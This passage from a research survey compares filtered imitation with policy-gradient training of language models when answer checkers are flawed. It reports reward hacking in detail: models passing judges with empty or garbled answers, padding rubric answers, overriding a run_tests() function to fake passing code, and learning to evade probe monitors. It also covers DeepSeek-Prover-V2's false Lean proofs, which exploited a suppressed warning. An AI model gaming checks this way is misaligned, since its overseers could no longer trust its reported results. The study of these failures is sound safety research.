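Rule-based answer checkers have the opposite weakness. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers for mathematics. When the checkers approved an answer, it was right over 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and give answers in forms the rules don't recognize.

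Huang and colleagues tried to recover these correct answers by having a language model review everything the rules rejected. On a fixed set of answers, the combination missed fewer correct answers than the rules alone, and its precision stayed above 98%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using such combinations, some of which improved its accuracy by more than 3 points over rules alone. But when the reviewer was a model they had fine-tuned for the job, Qwen learned to fool it. The reviewer's rewards kept rising while rewards checked by GPT-4o did not, and Gupta and Joshi estimate that the two diverged around step 450. This reviewer had been more accurate on the fixed set than the untuned models. In later tests, simple tricks such as empty characters or garbled text fooled most of the judging models.

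Chance can determine whether a model finds such a trick. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed. Most of the false positives were empty answers, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge to reject the tokens that had caused false positives cut the average number per run from 655 to 42.

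According to the theory, selection has its greatest advantage with this kind of flaw. Suppose a model gives an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge approves every empty answer and 50% of answers overall. Perfect imitation would raise the rate of empty answers to 0.2% but no further. GRPO can keep raising it, because the same empty answer earns reward on every question. As with other exploits, imitation would offer less protection on questions the model can't solve.

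### Rubrics

For open-ended questions, a developer can give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In the others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

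Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On an independent medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving.

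The share could have risen without the model exploiting the judge any faster. As the model runs out of criteria it can genuinely satisfy, wrong credits would make up more of the new credits even if their number stayed the same. The types of error also barely changed during training. The most common was giving credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

A stronger judge can't fix a bad rubric. On medical questions, the panel using the rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the starting model on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding.

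Selection would probably push a model in the same direction. Rubric scores are graded, so a long answer that meets more criteria ranks above a short, accurate one. A single round would limit the damage, but the effect would compound over further rounds, as with other graded scores.

### Rewards that stop teaching

Model judges can be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are 124,416 possible cases, so a program can check every combination and find which features matter. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the relevant features and no others.

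The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with a form of REINFORCE that compares answers within groups, as GRPO does. They used the exact reward in some runs and a flawed version in others. The model scored 0.731 before training.

| Training reward | True reward on new rules |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Judging model (Claude Haiku) | 0.865 |
| Only checks the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
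| Misreads each cited feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Only checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

When the verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough, the model learned to cite nearly every feature. By the end of training, its explanations listed an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in the other. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features when three decided the case. The run that averaged 7.5 features received an average verifier score of 0.940 on new rules.

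Checking only the decision caused a different problem. Almost every answer had the right decision from the start, so the yes-or-no reward was soon 1 for whole groups. The advantages were then all zero, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Egashira and colleagues saw the same saturation with the checker that accepted nearly correct sums, which approved almost every answer by about step 50. The model can still change when the reward is saturated. In one run of a second implementation, true reward ended 0.094 below that of a model trained on the exact reward, while the proxy reward stayed near its maximum.

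Arunkumar and colleagues propose checking a verifier before training by measuring its selection error, or how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. Selection error was 50% for the decision-only verifier and 21% for the one that checked whether the features were enough. In the first set of experiments, damage grew with selection error, and faster for verifiers that overrated explanations than for those that underrated them. The second implementation gave the same ordering, but padding did much less damage (0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22), and the researchers could not explain why. Selection error should therefore help a developer rank verifiers but not predict how much damage one will do.

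Selection error is the chance that best-of-2 picks the worse explanation from such a pair, so it applies directly to imitation. With the decision-only verifier, selection would be close to random. A filter would keep nearly every sample, and a model that perfectly imitated its own unfiltered samples would not change. GRPO skips such steps, but a developer using selection would keep fine-tuning, and a real model could drift by copying the random quirks of a finite sample.

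Padding is harder to predict. If the developer kept every explanation whose listed features were sufficient, long lists would pass more often than short ones, so the average length would rise. A model that imitated the kept explanations perfectly would stop lengthening its lists after one round and would never cite a set of features it had not already been producing. If the developer kept only the highest-scoring explanations, the padding could grow from round to round.

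## Comparisons on the same task with the same checker

Several studies have compared imitation and a policy gradient on the same task with the same checker. Most used a nearly exact answer key, so they measure how much each method improves the model but provide little evidence about which would exploit a flawed checker more.

### Where filtered imitation keeps up

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K, starting from Llama-2 models they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. In each round of expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions to every training question from the model, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and fine-tuned the original base model on the rest. For PPO, they sampled 1,024 solutions at a time, four per question, and trained for 4,000 steps. Some runs also used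 an outcome reward model, like the one in Uesato and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | 7B accuracy | 13B accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked solutions only | 41% | 48% |
| PPO, answer key | 44% | 51% |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 46% | 51% |
| Expert iteration, answer key | 48% | 53% |
| Expert iteration, outcome reward model | 48% | 53% |

Expert iteration did best and levelled off after two rounds. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that PPO gained little from its fresh samples because the models rarely produced new kinds of solution. Expert iteration may also have drawn more samples. Two rounds of 96 samples for each of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions come to about 1.4 million samples, while PPO's settings imply about 256,000 if each step used one batch of 256.

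In the runs with a reward model, both methods used an imperfect checker, and neither lost accuracy. But exploitation would appear as a reward-model score that rises faster than accuracy, so it can't be detected from accuracy alone.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested RAFT, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with new samples in every iteration. Their variant RAFT++ borrows PPO's correction for slightly outdated samples and its limit on the size of each update, but still trains only on approved answers. They tuned every method and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks:

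| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models. This is expected, since fine-tuning on approved answers and REINFORCE start with the same gradient direction, and RAFT++ always samples again before the model has changed much.

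Xiong and colleagues trace GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to questions on which every sampled answer is wrong. Their REINFORCE gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so these questions pushed the model away from all its attempts without showing it a better one. Dropping them improved REINFORCE more than dropping the questions the model always got right. GRPO automatically drops both kinds, and a filter that keeps only right answers also drops the questions the model always fails.

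One of their tests makes me doubt this is the full explanation. Subtracting each question's average reward also gives zero weight to questions whose answers are all wrong, yet that version of REINFORCE did not get a higher reward.

They also found that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations and then fell behind. Its answers had become much less varied, which left it fewer new solutions to learn from. With a flawed checker, this loss of variety could make the model less likely to find a new exploit, but also less likely to drop one it already used.

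### A gap of 8 to 11 points

Chaudhry found a much larger gap on the counting problems, which ask for a single number after filtering and transforming a range of integers. The experiment used three sets of training prompts. One had 100 problems that Qwen3-4B-Base usually solved, and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. The third kept the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved on at least one but not all of eight attempts. Before training, the model got 67.3% of the test problems right. The figures below are averages over three seeds:

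| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

On the third set, RFT drew about a quarter fewer samples than GRPO. That probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead, which was similar on the other two sets, where both methods drew the same number. Chaudhry tried nine configurations of RFT on each set and only one of GRPO. GRPO's answers were longer and hit the length limit more often, and cut-off answers counted as failures. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points.

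Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. After GRPO training on the mixed prompts, the model solved 58% of the hard test problems, compared with 29% before training and 23% to 30% for the RFT models. The untrained model could already solve most of these problems occasionally. Given 64 attempts, it solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems at least once, and the GRPO models did no better. GRPO made occasional successes more reliable, and with a flawed checker it could do the same for occasional exploits.

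Chaudhry then ran three rounds of RFT on the 73 sometimes-solved problems, sampling from the latest model each time. Accuracy rose 3.2 points, from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap. This estimate is rough because the iterated version also took more training steps and used more samples, and re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

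Two controls, each run once, used GRPO with a reward that ignored correctness. Accuracy fell to 47.7% when a coin flip decided the reward. It was 63.7% when every finished response that stated a final answer earned the reward, compared with 78.7% for a correctness reward with the same seed.

The format-only reward is a badly flawed checker, and its results depend on how one measures accuracy. The figures above come from always choosing the most likely token. When the model sampled its answers at random, the format-only run raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. About 77% of the untrained model's samples stated an answer in the requested form. If those were the samples that passed, and they included every right answer, a model that imitated them perfectly would reach only about 55%. GRPO probably gained the rest by making the model's most common answers even more common, as the theory of exact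 policy gradients predicts. Chaudhry did not run RFT with this reward, so we can't compare the methods on it.

### How often each method resamples

Chaudhry names infrequent resampling by RFT as a possible reason why the gap was so much larger than in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, and the gain from iterating RFT gives this some support. But resampling can't explain all the results:

| Study | How often imitation sampled | How often policy gradient sampled | Policy gradient's lead |
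| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Havrilla and colleagues, 7B | 2 rounds | About 250 batches | −4 points |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen | Every iteration | Every iteration | 0.2 points over RAFT++, 4.0 over RAFT |
| Chaudhry, single round | Once | 300 batches | 8.4 to 10.9 points |
| Chaudhry, iterated | 3 rounds | 300 batches | 7.7 points |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Continually | Continually | About 12.6 points |

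The last of these studies, *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), trained models to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. RAFT and GRPO both sampled from the current model throughout and took the same number of gradient steps. GRPO scored higher than RAFT by nearly the same margin for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest RAFT model scored 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% expected from random guessing.

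This task may be unusually hard for imitation because about a third of random guesses are right. RAFT trains on every lucky guess at full weight, while GRPO also makes the wrong guesses less likely, so much of the effect of guessing cancels out. In theory this mostly reduces noise, but that could matter a great deal in a short run. Equal numbers of steps also didn't mean equal compute. At 14 billion parameters, a GRPO step used nearly three times as much compute as a RAFT step.

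The amount and mix of data probably matter too. Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's RFT made several passes over answers to at most 100 problems, most of them easy. RFT might have done better with an equal number of kept answers per problem, since GRPO gained most on the hard problems. Equalizing the number would be risky with a flawed checker, as in the earlier example of easy and hard prompts.

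### Achieving less and exploiting less

A method that changes the model less usually also exploits a flaw in the checker less, as PPO did at equal KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' experiments. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, RFT raised accuracy by 2.3 points and GRPO by 11.5. If a flawed checker had added one point of exploits for every five points of accuracy, RFT would look five times safer than GRPO, but a developer could get the same accuracy and the same level of exploits by stopping GRPO early.

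There is some evidence of this among policy-gradient algorithms. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three of them on an exploitable reward. On a 2-billion-parameter model, RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, reached a high reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The paper attributes GRPO's relative stability to its reward normalization, which slows both convergence and exploitation. It recommends GRPO when a reward is unreliable, but if slower learning is the whole reason, stopping RLOO earlier would give the same protection. The ranking also changed with model size.

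### Discarding exploits or penalizing them

Filtered imitation can only discard a bad answer, while a policy gradient can also push the model away from it. *Steering RL Training* tested how much this difference matters when a monitor looks for exploits. Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to LeetCode problems, with a prompt stating that a function called run_tests() would evaluate them. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. Before training, the model exploited this loophole or tried to on 0.09% of attempts. After 200 steps of GRPO, it exploited the loophole on about 79% of new problems.

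The researchers then added a monitor to GRPO to flag suspected exploits. In screening runs, flagged answers had no effect on the update. In penalty runs, GRPO penalized flagged answers by an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution. They ran each setting with three seeds.

With an exact monitor, both approaches worked. The final hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The small increase under screening is surprising because no exploit contributed to an update. It seems to have come from programs that solved the problem but also replaced run_tests(). The monitor did not count these as exploits, so GRPO kept rewarding them, and attempts to replace the tests became more common. A selection filter that checks only whether the code is correct would also keep these programs.

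Screening and the penalty differed more when the monitors were imperfect. Screening failed in one of three runs with a probe that read the model's internal activations, and in two of three with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The penalty based on the probe prevented hacking in all three runs, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

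Penalties harmed the model's ability to solve problems more than screening did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). This is probably because penalizing an honest program that was wrongly flagged discourages good code, while screening only discards the program. A more accurate monitor improved performance under both approaches, but its accuracy had no significant relationship with the hacking rate. Three seeds were too few to tell whether there is one, because most runs either avoided hacking almost completely or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%.

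Penalties can also be too small. In the run that failed, the monitor was 90% accurate. A caught exploit still earned 0.5 for correct formatting and a missed one earned 3.5, so exploits earned 0.8 on average. An honest but wrong program earned 0.5, so GRPO continued to favor exploits over honest failures. A penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have lowered the average for exploits to −0.1.

Screening can fail when the monitor flags too much. In one run, it removed most of each batch, and the exploits it missed then dominated what was left. Filtered imitation has the same weakness on hard problems. If a monitor misjudges a random 10% of answers, each round of perfect imitation would cut the ratio of exploits to correct solutions ninefold. That is good protection on problems the model sometimes solves, but on a problem it never solves, the missed exploits are the only answers left to imitate.

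*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper based on this project, added a medical task that partly rewards flattery. The best interventions again performed as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

Negative updates are a less dependable advantage than the three-seed results suggested. In a later study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained ten seeds per setting for 400 steps on the coding task. Most runs learned to hack despite ordinary penalties from a probe or a judge. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but in the harshest setting 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. The authors treat screening as a weaker signal than a penalty, and it had no benefit when the monitor was a judge. They still recommend it when the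 monitor is a probe, because penalties taught the model to evade the probe.

Discarding exploits seems to work best before the model uses them regularly. On *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues found that removing exploits from the imitation data kept later hacking near zero. When they instead left the exploits in and penalized hacking during the GRPO stage, hacking fell below 20% and the true reward recovered. Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones.

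### Injected errors under both methods

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), which added errors to the verdicts on programming solutions, comes closest to a direct comparison under a flawed checker. For rejection sampling on a fixed set of samples, false negatives did almost no harm. Removing three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem lowered accuracy on new problems by 0.03 points, well within the noise. Accuracy fell by 1.58 points in the setting with 25% false positives. This supports the earlier calculation that a filter can reject many right answers without much harm as long as it approves few wrong ones.

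The same errors had quite a different effect on a learner that sampled from the current model. Rejecting a quarter of the correct solutions reduced the true score of its samples from 0.696 to 0.608, because training pushed the model away from programs that worked. False positives had a weaker effect, since groups in which every answer passed gave no signal. Rad and colleagues found the opposite under GRPO, perhaps because their model failed most problems at first, which made approvals rare, whereas rejections are rare when most answers pass.

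So the same checker can harm one method much more than the other, and which method does better depends on the kind of error. But these figures measure accuracy lost to injected errors, not how quickly each method would learn an exploit.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training only on rejected answers, the reverse of selection. The method is meant for checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose approvals may be wrong, and it aims to avoid directly reinforcing false positives. With plain REINFORCE and fresh samples, the average update would be the same as when training only on approved answers, because the change only subtracts a constant from every reward. The proposed method also weights its updates and measures them against a reference model, so it could behave differently. The paper acknowledges that negative examples show the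 model what to avoid but not what to do instead.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare how many exploits the same model produces when trained by filtered imitation and by policy gradient against a checker with a known, learnable flaw. Gupta and Joshi report no such comparison in their survey. Existing test environments would make the experiment fairly easy to run. The LeetCode environment and *Countdown-Code* both have a learnable exploit and a reliable way to detect it, and Arunkumar and colleagues have a task with an exact score for every explanation.

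In the LeetCode environment, GRPO drew 51,200 samples in 200 steps. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems, so a single RFT round with the same budget would keep about 10,000 correct programs. At an exploit rate of 0.09% per sample, the kept programs would include at most 46 exploits, or less than 0.5% of the training data. As a rough prediction, I expect the resulting model would rarely hack on most problems, compared with a rate of about 79% after GRPO.

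That result would look like a clear win for imitation, but it might only show that RFT had learned less. GRPO took 80 to 100 steps to discover the loophole, so a copy of the model saved at step 50 might match RFT's accuracy with almost no hacking. A useful experiment therefore needs several versions of each method:

| Training method | New samples | Rejected answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RFT, all approved answers | Once | Ignored |
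| RFT, one approved answer per problem | Once | Ignored |
| Expert iteration | 3 or 30 rounds | Ignored |
| RAFT | Every step | Ignored |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | Every step | Made less likely |
| GRPO, KL penalty | Every step | Made less likely |

Comparing the two RFT versions would show how much the choice of approved answers matters. Comparing RFT with expert iteration and RAFT would show the effect of resampling. RAFT and GRPO differ mainly in how they treat rejected answers, but GRPO also gives more weight to rare approvals. An extra GRPO run without that weighting would separate the two effects. The version with a KL penalty would test the theoretical result that selection and penalized policy gradients can have the same optimum.

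Every method should start from the same weights and use the same problems, checker and total number of samples. If researchers tune each method by the flawed checker's score, they may select the settings under which the model exploits the flaw most. They could instead tune each method with the exact checker and use the same settings with the flawed one. Running every method with both checkers would separate harm caused by the flaw from ordinary differences in learning.

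The researchers should mainly measure acceptance, correctness and the exploit share, as Moya and colleagues did, on new problems throughout training. Reporting them separately for easy and hard problems would test the prediction that imitation gives little protection where correct answers are rare. The researchers should also vary how common the exploit is at the start, for example 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and include a second flaw that requires a different exploit for each problem.

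Hacking tends to be either heavy or nearly absent in any one run, so the experiment would need many seeds. If hacking were heavy in three of ten RFT runs and seven of ten GRPO runs, a standard exact test would give a p-value of 0.18. With the same proportions in 20 runs of each method, the p-value would be 0.03.

The most important comparison would be between models with the same true accuracy. If RFT led to less hacking than GRPO at equal sample budgets but not at equal accuracy, it would only seem safer because it optimizes more weakly. If it also led to less hacking at equal accuracy, imitation would have a real advantage. If that advantage disappeared when RAFT resampled at every step, it would come from infrequent sampling, and developers would lose it as they added rounds to improve performance.

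## What developers' training reports show

Until someone runs that experiment, developers' training reports offer some indirect evidence. They record which checkers a company used to select training data and which it used as the reward in reinforcement learning. A company that had seen its models exploit a checker might use that checker only to select data. But companies also choose methods based on cost, and they rarely train the same model both ways.

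### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, V1 to V5. Until V4, Meta used only best-of-n filtering, in which a reward model chose among answers from the latest 70-billion-parameter model. After that, it also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 models on the answers chosen from the large model rather than on their own.

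The reward models made many mistakes. On new comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with Meta's annotators 63.2% of the time. Agreement was 80.7% when annotators thought one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw little or no difference. Choosing the best of many samples often means choosing among a few similar top answers, where the reward model was probably not much better than chance.

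Before each new round, Meta collected fresh comparisons of the latest models' answers and used them to update the reward models, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. Once annotators have seen answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model, their new labels can remove the advantage those answers had. Meta's experience therefore doesn't show that it is safe to keep selecting answers with an unchanging reward model.

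Meta reported one regression, in which V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Until then, each version had trained only on samples from the one before it. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and says this fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. It treated the regression as forgetting, which seems likelier than the model exploiting the checker. But even if the fix worked, that wouldn't show which was the cause, because older samples would also dilute a recently learned exploit.

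*Llama 2* compares selection with PPO on exploration but not on reward hacking. It notes that selection tries more answers per prompt, and that PPO's more frequent resampling matters less when developers repeat the selection. It also measures the potential gain from selection as the gap between the highest and the median reward among up to 100 samples. Because the reward is a proxy, a high-scoring exploit would widen this gap as much as an excellent answer would.

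*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on answers selected by a reward model, followed by DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but chose DPO because it found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Since DPO also penalizes rejected answers, Meta didn't rely on imitation alone to train Llama 3.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated between the two methods. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning to start the model off, then applied reinforcement learning. It then used rejection sampling and fine-tuned again, on data that included writing and other non-reasoning tasks. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning a second time to make the model more helpful and harmless and to further improve its reasoning.

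The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that only fixed rules determined the reward in the first reinforcement-learning stage. These rules checked whether the answer was right, had the required format, and stayed in one language. The fine-tuning set that followed had about 800,000 samples. Neural reward models trained on preferences were used only in the last stage. According to the survey, rules let fragile reasoning skills develop safely, and neural rewards became feasible only once those skills were established.

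This is the clearest sign in these early reports that a developer treated the two uses of a checker differently. The developer used imitation to train the model on tasks without an answer key before using any neural reward model for reinforcement learning. The caution seems justified, because the model in Huang and colleagues' later experiment learned to fool its judge.

However, DeepSeek had other reasons for including a selection stage. Its earlier model R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, gave answers that were hard to read and mixed languages. Selection also can't undo everything the first stage taught, since unsound reasoning that reached right answers could still enter the fine-tuning set. With four stages in sequence, an exploit in the finished model would be hard to trace to any one of them.

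### False proofs in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek's theorem provers did learn an exploit during training that used both expert iteration and GRPO. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, either directly or after reasoning in words. They used expert iteration to collect data for direct proofs, with each round covering problems that earlier rounds had not solved. They then trained the reasoning mode with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for an approved proof and 0 otherwise. The smaller model was trained on samples from the larger model's reinforcement learning and on the expert-iteration proofs, then went through the same GRPO stage.

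Ren and colleagues tested both models on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. With 1,024 attempts per problem, they reported these numbers of solutions:

| Model | Direct proofs | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion parameters | 16 | 49 |

Oddly, the small model did twice as well on this benchmark without reasoning first, though reasoning had helped it on every other benchmark. It also solved 13 problems that the large model had not. Ren and colleagues noticed that it often used functions for finite cardinal numbers, such as Cardinal.toNat. They presented this as a skill gained through reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

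Neither proof was valid. Wang Jingting pointed this out the day after the release in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) had started on the Lean community's forum. The proofs seemed to contain nothing of substance apart from a command called apply?, which searches Lean's library for a result that would prove the current goal. If it finds none, it can fill the gap with "sorry", a placeholder that people use to mark unfinished work. InfoQ (2025) reported similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI.

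Lean normally warns when a proof contains a placeholder. But in the version DeepSeek used, a failed `apply?` could suppress that warning if the proof also contained a certain kind of step, such as one with `Cardinal.toNat`. Lean then left the theorem out of its records without reporting an error. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks whether a proof is valid, never accepted these proofs. A co-author of the paper said the previous prover's checker had relied on warnings and the new one should work the same way. Without a warning, the checker counted the proof as complete.

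In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) discusses which checks could have caught the problem. Compiling the proofs would not have been enough. Running lean4checker, which rechecks finished proofs with the kernel, would not have been enough either, because the false theorem was never there to check. Using Lean to list the axioms the theorem depended on would have worked, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist.

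The damage to the published scores seems small. Outside checks of the 439 solutions DeepSeek had released for another benchmark, miniF2F, found one false proof, on a validation problem. The PutnamBench solutions were not public at the time. If all 13 of the small model's extra solutions were false, the combined total would fall from 62 to the large model's 49. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a report on a later prover, gives the large model's total as 47. The two false proofs in the appendix came from the small model, so they don't explain that difference. The July 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper still presented the pattern as a skill.

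### Which stage taught the exploit?

The false miniF2F proof suggests that expert iteration was at least partly responsible, although several people in Jiang's thread speculated that reinforcement learning was to blame. Ren and colleagues report that 220 of the 244 validation problems were solved during a stage that combined expert iteration with a curriculum of smaller subproblems. A later search with the large model solved two more, both from the AIME competition. Judging by its name, the problem with the false proof is not from AIME, so the proof probably passed during the earlier stage and was added to the fine-tuning data. The false PutnamBench proofs were also direct proofs, the kind that expert iteration taught, whereas GRPO trained the reasoning mode.

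The large model's output is some evidence against this explanation. That model also learned from expert-iteration proofs, yet Ren and colleagues did not see the pattern in its output. GRPO may have strengthened the pattern in the small model, or the small model may have used `apply?` because it got stuck more often. Comparing proofs from just before and just after GRPO would help settle the question.

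DeepSeek's expert iteration favoured false positives because it concentrated on the hardest problems. Once a false proof passes, the problem no longer counts as unsolved, so later rounds no longer search for a real proof. For GRPO, DeepSeek then chose problems that the fine-tuned model could already solve but that were still challenging for it. A problem that it could "solve" only with the exploit might have qualified.

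However, the exploit did not come to dominate the model's proofs. Rute was surprised that the model didn't use it more, since the exploit seemed to make almost anything provable. One reply suggested that the model hadn't trained for long enough. That is possible, but the exploit also required two unusual steps in the same proof, so it would have been rare in the early samples.

### Filters in 2026 reports

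By 2026, developers commonly used rejection sampling to train agents, which are models that complete tasks by running code and using other tools. Some developers add filters that use information beyond the verifier's verdict.

*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes models that answer questions about weather data. For questions with checkable answers, the developers used rejection sampling, reinforcement learning, or both in that order. In rejection sampling, they kept an answer only if it was right and the server had recorded a call to the tool that the question required. This excludes answers guessed without looking at the data. Because the record comes from the server, a model can't pass the filter by writing that it used the tool. But it could still call the tool, ignore the result and guess.

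A model with 4 billion parameters passed both tests in 31.7% of roughly 5,700 attempts, and one with 27 billion passed both in 55.0% of about the same number. The developers kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter text. This limit gives more weight to lucky guesses on hard questions, as in the earlier example of easy and hard prompts. The preference for short attempts could also favour shortcuts.

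The report on *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes selection between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote four attempts per question, and the filters, including the one for agreement among samples discussed earlier, left about a million examples. The developers trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples, then put it through the second stage. They used selection because they considered reinforcement learning an expensive way to produce reasoning on a large scale. Starting from a fresh copy discards the first stage's changes to the weights, but the new copy can still learn any exploit that gets through the filters.

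*WEFT* (2026) filters a teacher's work one task at a time. The teacher completes a chain of tasks, and a verifier checks each before the next begins. If one fails, the developers restore the state from before that task and let the teacher retry it. If the teacher passes each of ten tasks 80% of the time, filtering whole chains would keep 11% of them, while allowing up to three retries per task would keep 98%. Retrying also admits more chains with hard tasks, where false passes are more likely. Later tasks start from the state that earlier ones left, so a false pass can affect everything that follows.

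*Marathoner* (2026) reports selection on a larger scale. The teacher, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three software environments for agents. The developers kept 40,820 successful attempts and fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on them. If Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each environment, they kept about 26%. At that rate, if hypothetically 1% of all attempts were exploits that passed the checker, exploits would make up about 4% of the training data. In Countdown-Code, a smaller share was enough to cause later hacking.

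One advantage of a fixed training set over a live reward is that the developer can inspect it before training. The extra filters in these reports make use of this, but they are also a reason not to treat the reports as evidence about selection with the verifier alone.

### The few control runs

Developers report most of these choices without a comparison, but *daVinci-Agency* (2026) includes one for rejection sampling. Its developers fine-tuned the model GLM-4.6 on samples for 1,181 queries, once with this filter and once without. The average score across five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.421 after training with the filter and 0.205 after training without it.

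The filter made a large difference, but mostly by preventing harm, since the model trained with it gained only 0.016 over the original. The drop without the filter is surprising because the report describes the method as self-distillation, and training a model on its own unfiltered samples should change it little. Either the samples differed from what the model would normally produce on the benchmarks, or the fine-tuning itself did damage that good samples partly offset. The experiment had no reinforcement-learning run, so it shows that filtering helped but not whether selection is safer than reinforcement learning.

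Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of filtering training attempts for agents that repair software. Discarding every attempt that failed the tests raised the rate of successful repairs by 2.4%. Keeping failed attempts, but not training on the steps that a language model judged wrong, raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. The more successful method therefore relied on a fallible model to select steps from attempts that had failed the tests. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used to measure the repair rate, can also accept incorrect repairs.

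*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes an attempt at rejection sampling that the developers left out because it gave minimal gains for the compute it needed. Companies have little incentive to write up methods they abandoned, and even less to describe exploits they fixed before release, so published recipes probably make selection look more reliable than it is. The false Lean proofs are known because DeepSeek printed two of them and released its miniF2F solutions for others to check.
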